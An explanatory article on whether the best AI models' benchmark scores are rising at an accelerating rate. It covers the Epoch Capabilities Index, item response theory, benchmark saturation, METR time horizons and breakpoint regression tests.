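# Testing whether the best AI benchmark scores are rising at an accelerating rate

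## What would it mean for AI progress to speed up?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. The same model can score very differently on different benchmarks, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a hard American math competition for high-school students. Both figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results.

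Developers release new models every few weeks, and the best score on most benchmarks rises over time. Some researchers now argue that it is rising faster than it used to. Epoch AI analyzed data up to December 2025 and estimated that the best models' scores on its own index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Checking such a claim requires definitions of "the best score" and "faster", as well as enough years of comparable data, which is harder to get than the definitions.

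### The best-score line

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single capability scale that Epoch AI builds by fitting one statistical model to results from many benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

Here are nine releases from Epoch AI's list, in order of date.

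| Model | Release date | ECI | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 126.2 |
| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 119.5 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 136.6 |
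| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 October 2024 | 134.3 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 142.7 |

The last column shows the best-score line, which is the highest score that any model had reached by each date. GPT-4 is the first model listed, so the line starts at 126.2. Claude 2 came out four months later and scored 119.5, which left the line unchanged. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 and raised the line to that level. In symbols, if model *i* came out on date *dᵢ* with score *sᵢ*, the line at date *t* is the maximum of *sᵢ* over all models with *dᵢ* ≤ *t*. A frontier model is one that raises the line on the day it comes out, and six of these nine models did so.

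The line moves only on release days and stays flat in between, as it did for nearly a year after GPT-4. Any improvement, however small, also counts as a record. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, so the lead is too small to establish that Claude 3 Opus was the better model.

The slope of the line is the number of points it gains per year. An estimate based on only two records depends heavily on which two are chosen. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the line gained 3.8 points in 15 months, or 3 points a year. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, it gained 12.7 points in six months, or about 26 a year. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the field's pace, so analysts fit a straight line through many records at once.

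### Rising, rising fast, and rising faster

AI progress is speeding up only if scores are rising at an increasing rate. Someone who says that AI is speeding up may mean this, or may mean only that scores are rising, or rising fast.

The claim that the best score is rising is almost trivially true, because the best score to date cannot fall. If every developer spent a year releasing worse models, the line would stay flat. The claim that scores are rising fast is about the line's slope, and it requires some idea of what a slow rise would look like. Scores are accelerating if the slope is steeper later than it was earlier.

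Progress can be fast without accelerating. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen along a straight line at 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 162.5, within a point of that line. This pace is fast but constant. It is evidence of a speed-up only when compared with the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without such reasoning, from GPT-4 to February 2025.

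### Four shapes a trend can take

A line with two different slopes can bend in more than one way. The invented series below all start at 100.

| Year | Constant slope | Lasting change of slope | One-off jump | Growing slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 104 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 112 |
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 124 |
| 4 | 140 | 150 | 150 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 170 | 160 | 160 |
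| 6 | 160 | 190 | 170 | 184 |

With a constant slope, the score gains 10 points every year. With a lasting change of slope, it gains 10 points a year until year 3 and 20 a year from then on. In the jump series, it gains 10 points a year except for a single year when it gains 20. In the growing-slope series, it gains 4 points, then 8, then 12, with each year's gain 4 points larger than the last.

The jump and the lasting change of slope are identical through year 4, when both reach 150. No statistical method could tell them apart without data from later releases. If each pattern continues to year 10, the constant slope reaches 200, the jump 210, the lasting change 270 and the growing slope 320.

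A slope can also increase by a growing amount each year. On an exponential curve, each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the previous year's. On a hyperbola, the score grows without limit as it approaches a definite date. For example, the formula 60/(6 − *t*) gives 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60 for years 0 to 5, and has no value in year 6. A hyperbola may still describe real scores well over a short period, though nobody expects them to become infinite. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four.

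The curve that did best across those three measures consisted of separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising more steeply. In the ECI data, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 on the day o1-mini came out, and its line for the others stood at about 132.6, a gap worth roughly nine months of progress at the older pace. On any one measure, though, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the exact shape remains open.

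The timing also does not isolate a cause, because developers changed two things over the same few months. They used more reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that scores a model's attempts and makes the better ones more likely. They also increased inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer rather than to train.

### Why one benchmark cannot settle the matter

A single benchmark can give a misleading picture of acceleration because its scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. On OTIS Mock AIME, the best score in Epoch AI's data rose only from 1% in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 7% in April 2024. It then jumped to 47% in September 2024 (o1-mini) and 73% in December (o1), but didn't reach 91% until August 2025 (GPT-5). Judged by this benchmark alone, progress stalled, surged and then slowed within two and a half years. The surge is probably at least partly real, since the ECI,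 a composite index, also rises sharply in late 2024. But much of the early stall occurred because the problems were too hard for every 2023 model, and once a model scores 91%, even a much better successor can gain only nine more points.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the expected statistical error in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error.

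Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark with 400 questions as if it had 20, the square root, so that very large benchmarks do not look artificially precise. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, the expected error is about 7.8 percentage points, *R* is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which they class as high saturation. If the scores are 70% and 45%, the index is 0.07, and the benchmark can still distinguish the top models.

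Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks that they examined were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often. That share is imprecise, because when they compared the top three models instead of the top five, fewer than half of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, though the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are equally hard to tell apart but score well below the ceiling. Scores on a stagnant benchmark can start rising again when a new kind of model appears, much as they did on OTIS Mock AIME in September 2024.

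Epoch AI puts the useful life of a typical benchmark at one to three years before it saturates. Testing for a change of pace takes a decent stretch of data from both before and after the suspected change, and a short-lived benchmark seldom has both. GSM8K scores were nearly at the maximum by March 2023, so they show almost nothing of later progress. FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, shows almost nothing of earlier progress, because no model in Epoch AI's data scored above 2% on it before December 2024. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, a machine-learning coding test named WeirdML V2, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of slope could easily go unnoticed.

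### Two measures that span the years

Epoch AI introduced the ECI in October 2025 because saturation had made it hard to compare the best models by any single score. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, so harder ones can still distinguish between models after easier ones saturate. It requires at least four benchmark results per model. Data for the early years remains sparse, and Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

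The other long-run measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it from a collection of mostly software tasks that people have attempted while being timed. GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this figure describes how hard the tasks are for people. The model usually finishes them several times faster.

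*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, reports that the best time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Steady doubling can look like acceleration. A horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 at seven-month intervals gains 1 hour, then 2, then 4, so it curves sharply upwards on an ordinary chart. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of the horizon instead, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. By that convention, a speed-up means a shorter doubling time, for example if the horizon took only four months to go from 4 hours to 8. The steady series still accelerates when measured in hours, so anyone claiming a speed-up has to specify the scale.

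Time horizon measurements also saturate. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, described capabilities as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Why the pace matters

Most forecasts of AI capability start by extending a trend, so they depend heavily on which trend the forecaster chooses. Epoch AI's straight line for non-reasoning models, extended to June 2026, gives an ECI of about 144. The actual best score that month was 162.5.

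*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that ran into the same problem within weeks. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The long-run doubling time implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster and raised the median forecast to 24 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide to prove much, but Cotra concluded in early March that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

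Starting from five hours in late November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives about 48. Both are still straight lines on the logarithmic scale. A slope that keeps growing would lead to much higher values. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best people in practically every field) in less than a year.

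## How are scores from different benchmarks put on one scale?

The formula behind the ECI comes from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for comparing students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI models. They assume that one number describes a model's capability and that another number, on the same scale, describes a benchmark's difficulty. The expected score depends on the gap between the two:

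score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens near 100% for models far above that level and near 0% for models far below it.

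The slope determines how quickly a benchmark's scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 ECI points. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

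School testing usually uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score instead, because many benchmarks have no published question-level results. This makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with roughly 16,000 questions, counts as one score, but it would count as two if someone split it in half and entered both halves.

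### Fitting the scale to the scores

The paper's data consists of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark have no score. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest come from outside sources whose set-ups vary.

The fit estimates *C*, *D* and α together, because none of them can be observed directly. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts all the scores, and then adjusts these values to reduce the sum of the squared errors. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates for poorly measured models and benchmarks from becoming extreme. The fit has 253 free parameters and only about five scores for each. It doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force newer models to have higher estimated capabilities, which matters for any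 test of acceleration.

Two models can get comparable values without sharing a benchmark. In Epoch AI's table of results on three mathematics tests, Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, can link them because it shares a benchmark with each.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | no score |
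| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | no score | 87% |

Rearranging the formula gives α(*C* − *D*) = ln(score/(1 − score)), which is called the log-odds. When two models take the same benchmark, its difficulty cancels out, so the gap in capability is the gap in log-odds divided by the slope. On GSM8K, the log-odds are 0.85 for Llama 2-70B and 2.31 for GPT-4o mini, a gap of 1.47 when calculated before rounding. On OTIS Mock AIME, the gap in log-odds between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 is 4.49. If we assume for simplicity that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, GPT-4o mini is 7.3 points above Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 is 22.4 points above GPT-4o mini. That puts GPT-5 about 30 points above Llama 2-70B. The full fit, which estimates each slope separately, gave a gap of 33.

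An estimate from a single bridge is unreliable, though. With GPT-4 as the bridge (92% on GSM8K, 1% on OTIS Mock AIME), the same arithmetic gives a gap of about 40 points. Nearly all of the difference from the earlier estimate comes from replacing 7% with 1%, because near the bottom of the curve a few correct answers correspond to a large difference in capability. The real fit is less affected because it uses every bridge at once and measures its errors in percentage points, so a score of 1% where it predicted 5% has little effect. Even so, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have scored well.

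### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

Only the difference *C* − *D* enters the formula, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Doubling them all while halving every slope also changes nothing. Infinitely many sets of numbers therefore fit the data equally well, so someone has to choose which set to use.

The paper fixes its scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The public index (ECI) instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. This conversion puts GPT-4 at 125, close to the 126.2 in Epoch AI's current list.

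The current index also replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every model. Epoch AI rescales each plausible solution so that the two anchor models score exactly 130 and 150. The anchors' scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval gives the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

Changing a scale's zero point or the size of its unit cannot make steady progress look like acceleration. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' scores rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. Converted to ECI points, these rates are about 8 and 16 a year, and the later rate is still just under twice the earlier one.

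Refitting the index to new data can move models relative to each other. OpenAI's o1 scored 140.8 in an earlier version, based on 147 models, and scores 142.7 in the current list. Its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew from 10.8 points to 12.7, although o1 itself had not changed.

### Does the size of a step mean anything?

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI scale is linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Critics object that there is no good scale for AI capability. Benchmarks can show that one AI model is better than another, but the size of the gap comes from the assumptions of the statistical model.

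The ECI uses a logistic curve to put scores from different benchmarks on one scale. On this curve, a gain from 70% to 90% on a benchmark counts about 1.6 times as much as a gain from 50% to 70%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which counts the two gains equally. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8%, so the data gives little reason to prefer either.

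The method limits the choice of curve by requiring the same shape to fit every benchmark, easy or hard, after only shifting and stretching. If the capability scale were badly warped, curves for the easiest benchmarks would look different from curves for the hardest. Comparing the curves therefore gives some evidence about the scale, but that evidence depends on the assumption that all benchmarks share a shape, which nobody has a strong independent reason to believe.

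People's impressions of models don't match the scale especially well either. Ho and colleagues note that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On their scale, the later step is about 1.6 times as large as the earlier one. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the improvement less noticeable, and that the scarce data on early models may have distorted the estimate.

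For a test of acceleration, the trouble is that a change of scale can also change the shape of a trend. Let *C* be capability, which changes over time, and let *y* = *g*(*C*) be the same capability on another scale. If *g* is smooth and always increasing, both scales rank the models identically. Differentiating twice with respect to time gives:

*y*′ = *g*′*C*′

*y*″ = *g*′*C*″ + *g*″(*C*′)²

The term *g*′*C*″ is the acceleration on the original scale multiplied by the slope of *g*. The term *g*″(*C*′)² comes from the curvature of *g*. If capability rises at a constant rate, *C*″ is zero, but *y* still accelerates wherever *g* curves upwards. The second term is always zero only if *g* is a straight line, as in a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

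In this example of a logistic curve with a slope of 1, capability rises by one unit per step, from three units below a benchmark's difficulty to three units above it.

| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | – |
| −2 | 12% | 7 |
| −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 |

Although the underlying pace never changed, an analyst with only the first three gains would report that progress was speeding up, and one with only the last three would report a slowdown.

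Rescaling can also remove acceleration. The invented growing-slope series from earlier went 100, 104, 112, 124, 140, 160, 184. Subtracting 99.5 from each number and taking the square root gives 0.7, 2.1, 3.5, 4.9, 6.4, 7.8, 9.2, which rises by the same amount every year, apart from rounding. The two main measures of AI progress are related in a similar way. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady climb on the ECI would be exponential growth in the time horizon.

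### Can a sudden bend survive a change of scale?

Those who argue that progress sped up in 2024 can reply that the evidence points to a change of pace around a particular date. A smooth change of scale can bend a trend gradually, but it cannot create or remove an abrupt change in slope.

The formula for *y*′ supports this. Suppose capability rises at a rate *s*₁ until some date and at *s*₂ from then on. Capability does not jump on that date, so *g*′ is the same just before and just after it. The slope on the new scale therefore changes from *g*′*s*₁ to *g*′*s*₂ at that date, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is still *s*₂/*s*₁.

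However, analysts can't measure slopes at an instant, so they fit lines to a year or more of releases on each side of the corner, and the curvature of *g* builds up over that time. Take the invented series with a lasting change of slope: 100, 110, 120, 130, 150, 170, 190. Its yearly gain doubles from 10 to 20 after year 3. After subtracting 90 and taking the square root, the yearly gains are 1.3, 1.0, 0.8, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1. The corner still shows as the jump from 0.8 to 1.4, but the average gain rises only from 1.05 to 1.23, a speed-up factor of about 1.2 instead of 2. With a logarithm in place of the square root, the average gain falls by about a third after year 3.

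So the reply defends the claim that something changed abruptly, if it did, but does little to defend a figure such as "nearly twice as fast". It also depends on the bend being sharp, because a different scale could straighten the smoothly accelerating curves that did well in Epoch AI's comparison.

The reply also assumes that the slope of *g* doesn't itself change abruptly. But 22 of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, more than half, came out in April 2024 or later, and April 2024 is when they place the change of pace. Many of the newer tests involve long, multi-step tasks, such as repairing real software or operating a computer, and scores on them can rise sharply when a model improves slightly. A model that succeeds at each step with a probability of 90% completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time.

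The slope parameter is meant to correct for such differences, and it would if every benchmark followed a logistic curve and tested the same general ability. But if the new tests put more weight on skills that developers had just begun to train, part of the bend could come from the tests. Running older models on newer benchmarks is of limited help, because a score near 0% is weak evidence of how far behind a model is. The 2024 bend may still be real, but agreement among measures is weaker evidence for it if all of them switched to similar tests at about the same time.

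### Can one number describe capability?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the main reason to think a single number is informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the one-number model of Ho and colleagues explains an average of 81% of the variation in results. They also refitted it 100 times, leaving out a random share of the benchmarks each time. The median estimate of the best models' average pace of improvement was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 in the main analysis. This suggests that the estimate of the average pace is stable, but it doesn't show that the estimated change in pace is equally stable.

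They also checked whether developers inflate their models' capability estimates by targeting well-known benchmarks. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which large developers had published results than on the others, a gap equal to less than three months of progress. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced gaps about as large.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied principal component analysis, a method psychologists use to study general intelligence in people. It finds the single weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation among test-takers as possible. For 19 models with results on five benchmarks, this sum captured 90% of the variation, compared with usually 40–60% in human intelligence tests.

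Some of the 90% arises because newer models are better at everything, which would make even unrelated skills look connected. Removing a straight-line time trend from each benchmark lowered the share to 77%. The share was also 77% among seven models from April to September 2024, down from 92% among seven from the preceding year. Krakauer interprets this second drop as a sign that developers had begun to specialise. But seven models are very few for such a comparison, and no group large enough to test had a second component bigger than chance would produce.

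Krakauer also looked for a change in what the general component measures. Adding one model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the component by 6.4 degrees. A rotation of 90 degrees would make it unrelated to the old one. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set of models rotated the component by nearly as much, so the shift may reflect one unusual model more than a lasting change in the field.

Best scores on individual benchmarks offer a further check, because each benchmark's best score would follow a logistic curve over time if capability rose steadily and the ECI formula held. Krakauer fitted three curve shapes to the best scores on five benchmarks and compared the fits by AIC, which combines the distance from the data with a penalty for extra parameters (lower is better).

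| Benchmark | Records | Logistic | Gompertz (a lopsided S-curve) | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | **25.9** | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | **43.5** |
| MATH (competition maths) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | **36.0** |
| HumanEval (coding) | 10 | 35.8 | **34.7** | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 8 | **16.7** | 16.8 | 29.6 |

On MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the scores are too close to show which shape fits best, and the best-fitting curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%, which no model can reach. The results are clearer for GPQA Diamond, where both S-curves fit much better than the straight line, and for MATH, where the straight line fits best. The MATH result is only mild evidence against the formula, because the middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight and most of the MATH records could lie there. With at most ten records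 per benchmark, these fits can neither confirm nor rule out a common capability behind all five.

The statistical model's errors vary by developer, which is stronger evidence against a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing software. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that general capability dominates the scores, and that much of what remains is a profile typical of Claude models, which are strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics.

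Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have beaten their general ECI on software benchmarks in most generations. In mathematics, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general ECI, while earlier Claude models fell further below theirs. When a specialised model sets the record, the best score depends partly on how many of the index's benchmarks suit that model. The best-score line can therefore steepen somewhat when a different developer takes the lead or the mix of benchmarks changes, even if each skill keeps improving at the same pace.

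## How is the best-score line tested for a change of pace?

Once every model is on one scale, the test for a change of pace is to draw two lines through the record scores and compare how well they fit. A straight line represents a constant pace, and a line with one bend represents a pace that changed once. Epoch AI made this comparison for the ECI in December 2025, and its estimates of about 8 and 15 points a year come from the bent line.

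The method is much older than AI benchmarks. Muggeo notes in *segmented* (2008) that bent lines are common in epidemiology, occupational medicine, toxicology and ecology, where researchers sometimes look for the threshold at which an effect changes.

### A line with one bend

The method is easiest to follow on an invented series where the change of pace is known. The scores at times 0 to 6 are 0, 4, 8, 12, 20, 28 and 36, so the series gains 4 points per step up to time 3 and 8 points per step afterwards.

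An ordinary straight-line fit minimises the residual sum, the sum of the squared gaps between the scores and the line. For this series, the best line has a slope of 6 and a residual sum of 29.7. The scores lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, which is typical of a series that curves upwards.

A two-segment fit adds one term to the straight line:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c*·max(0, *t* − τ)

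Here τ is the breakpoint, the time at which the slope changes. The last term, which statisticians call a hinge, is zero before τ, so the slope there is *b*. After τ, the term grows by *c* per step, so the slope is *b* + *c*. Because the term starts from zero, the two segments always meet at the breakpoint. With *a* = 0, *b* = 4, *c* = 4 and τ = 3, the formula matches all seven scores exactly, so the residual sum is 0. At time 5, for example, the formula gives 4 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 28. The speed-up factor, (*b* + *c*)/*b*, is 2.

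For any given τ, ordinary least squares gives the best *a*, *b* and *c* in one step, but it doesn't give the best τ. Analysts therefore try many values of τ and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Here are five candidate values of τ for the invented series.

| Breakpoint tried | Slope before | Slope after | Residual sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
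| 3 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 17.4 |

A misplaced breakpoint also distorts the slopes. The speed-up factor is 3.8 with a breakpoint at time 1 and 1.8 with one at time 4.

In *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, Hansen (2015) used the same kind of search to test whether American economic growth slowed once government debt passed some share of GDP. Hansen tried 601 thresholds, and the best fit was at 43.8% of GDP. The standard error was 12 percentage points, so even 218 years of data located the bend only roughly. Hansen also had to assume that the two segments meet, and knew of no way to test that assumption.

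### From 149 models to 17 records

The public ECI left out models from before 2023, which would have given the test only 15 months of data before April 2024. Epoch AI therefore lowered the minimum number of benchmark results for earlier models from four to three, though every record-holder had at least four. It found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, so it started the series in December 2021 to avoid a long gap. The final data set has 149 models and runs to December 2025.

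The extra data hardly changed the order of the models. Claude 3 Haiku moved furthest, from 97th place to 102nd, and at most one other model moved by more than one place. This is only partly reassuring, because the test depends on the gaps between scores, which can change while the order stays the same.

Epoch AI fitted the lines only to the 17 models, out of 149, that beat every earlier one. It tried 5,000 breakpoints, several for each day, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates. It excluded the two ends, where one segment would be fitted to only a couple of releases, so it did not test for a change of pace in the last months of 2025.

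The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, a speed-up factor of 1.85. A single straight line through the same records rises by 10.9 points a year.

The table lists the 17 records. The last two columns show how far each score lies above (+) or below (−) each line after refitting both lines to the published scores.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Gap from straight line | Gap from two-segment fit |
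|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 104.0 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| GLaM | 13 December 2021 | 109.0 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 January 2022 | 110.0 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | +7.8 | +6.5 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | +4.1 | +5.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.6 | −5.6 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.3 | −6.1 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.3 | −6.0 | −2.5 |
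| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | −2.4 | +1.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 April 2025 | 144.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.8 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
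| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 | +3.1 | −0.3 |

The two-segment fit explains 96.5% of the variation in these scores, and the straight line explains 94.1%. Both figures are high because almost any rising line captures most of the variation in a series that climbs by 50 points. The residual sums differ much more, at 138.2 for the two-segment fit and 236.9 for the straight line.

Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, all released between February and May 2024, account for 90 of the 99 points by which the residual sum falls. The straight line runs about six points above their scores, while the two-segment fit runs only about two points above them. The evidence for a bend therefore depends heavily on how low the best score was in the spring of 2024, compared with the scores before and after.

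About three-quarters of the remaining residual sum comes from Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Early scores are also the least certain. Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110, while GPT-5 Pro's runs from 148 to 153, yet the fit weights both scores equally.

The December 2025 data may have the wrong date for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it scores at 132.3. Epoch AI now lists a May 2024 version at 127.2 and a September 2024 version at 132.7, so the 132.3 probably belongs to the later version. With the May version's score, Gemini 1.5 Pro would not have set a record in May, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have set one in June.

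Epoch AI also corrected its fitting method after publication. It had first found the slope on each side of the breakpoint separately, then moved the second line up or down to meet the first. This kept the second line's slope but could take the line further from its own points. After feedback, Epoch AI fitted both segments at once, joined by a hinge at the breakpoint. The slopes changed by only about 0.1 points a year, and the breakpoint moved from 9 April to 8 April.

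### Is the better fit worth two extra parameters?

A two-segment fit always fits the data at least as well as a straight line, because it becomes a straight line when *c* is zero. A commenter raised this objection under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong that ran a similar test on METR's time horizons. The reply was that the post used BIC for this reason.

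BIC works like AIC (lower is better) but penalises parameters differently:

AIC = *n*·ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n*·ln(RSS/*n*) + *k*·ln(*n*)

Here RSS is the residual sum of squares, *n* is the number of points and *k* is the number of parameters. Epoch AI had 17 points. It counted two parameters for the straight line (*a* and *b*) and four for the two-segment fit (*a*, *b*, *c* and τ). Each parameter adds 2 to AIC and ln(17), or about 2.8, to BIC.

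The first term is 44.8 for the straight line and 35.6 for the two-segment fit, an improvement of 9.2. The two extra parameters add 4 points to AIC and 5.7 to BIC. The two-segment fit still has the lower AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and, by a smaller margin, the lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). With 17 data points, a bend has to cut the residual sum by at least 21% to lower AIC and 28% to lower BIC, and this one cut it by 42%.

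Aho et al. (2017) stress that only the difference between two models' AIC values is informative, so an AIC of 43.6 means nothing by itself. They also stress that AIC values for different response variables are not comparable. Converting ECI points into another unit would change both AIC values by the same amount, so their difference would stay the same. But AIC can't settle whether progress should be measured in ECI points or in their logarithm, because those are different response variables.

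The ratio of support is e raised to half the difference in AIC or BIC. The AIC difference of 5.2 gives e^2.6, or about 13.5. The BIC difference, about 3.5 before rounding, gives 5.7.

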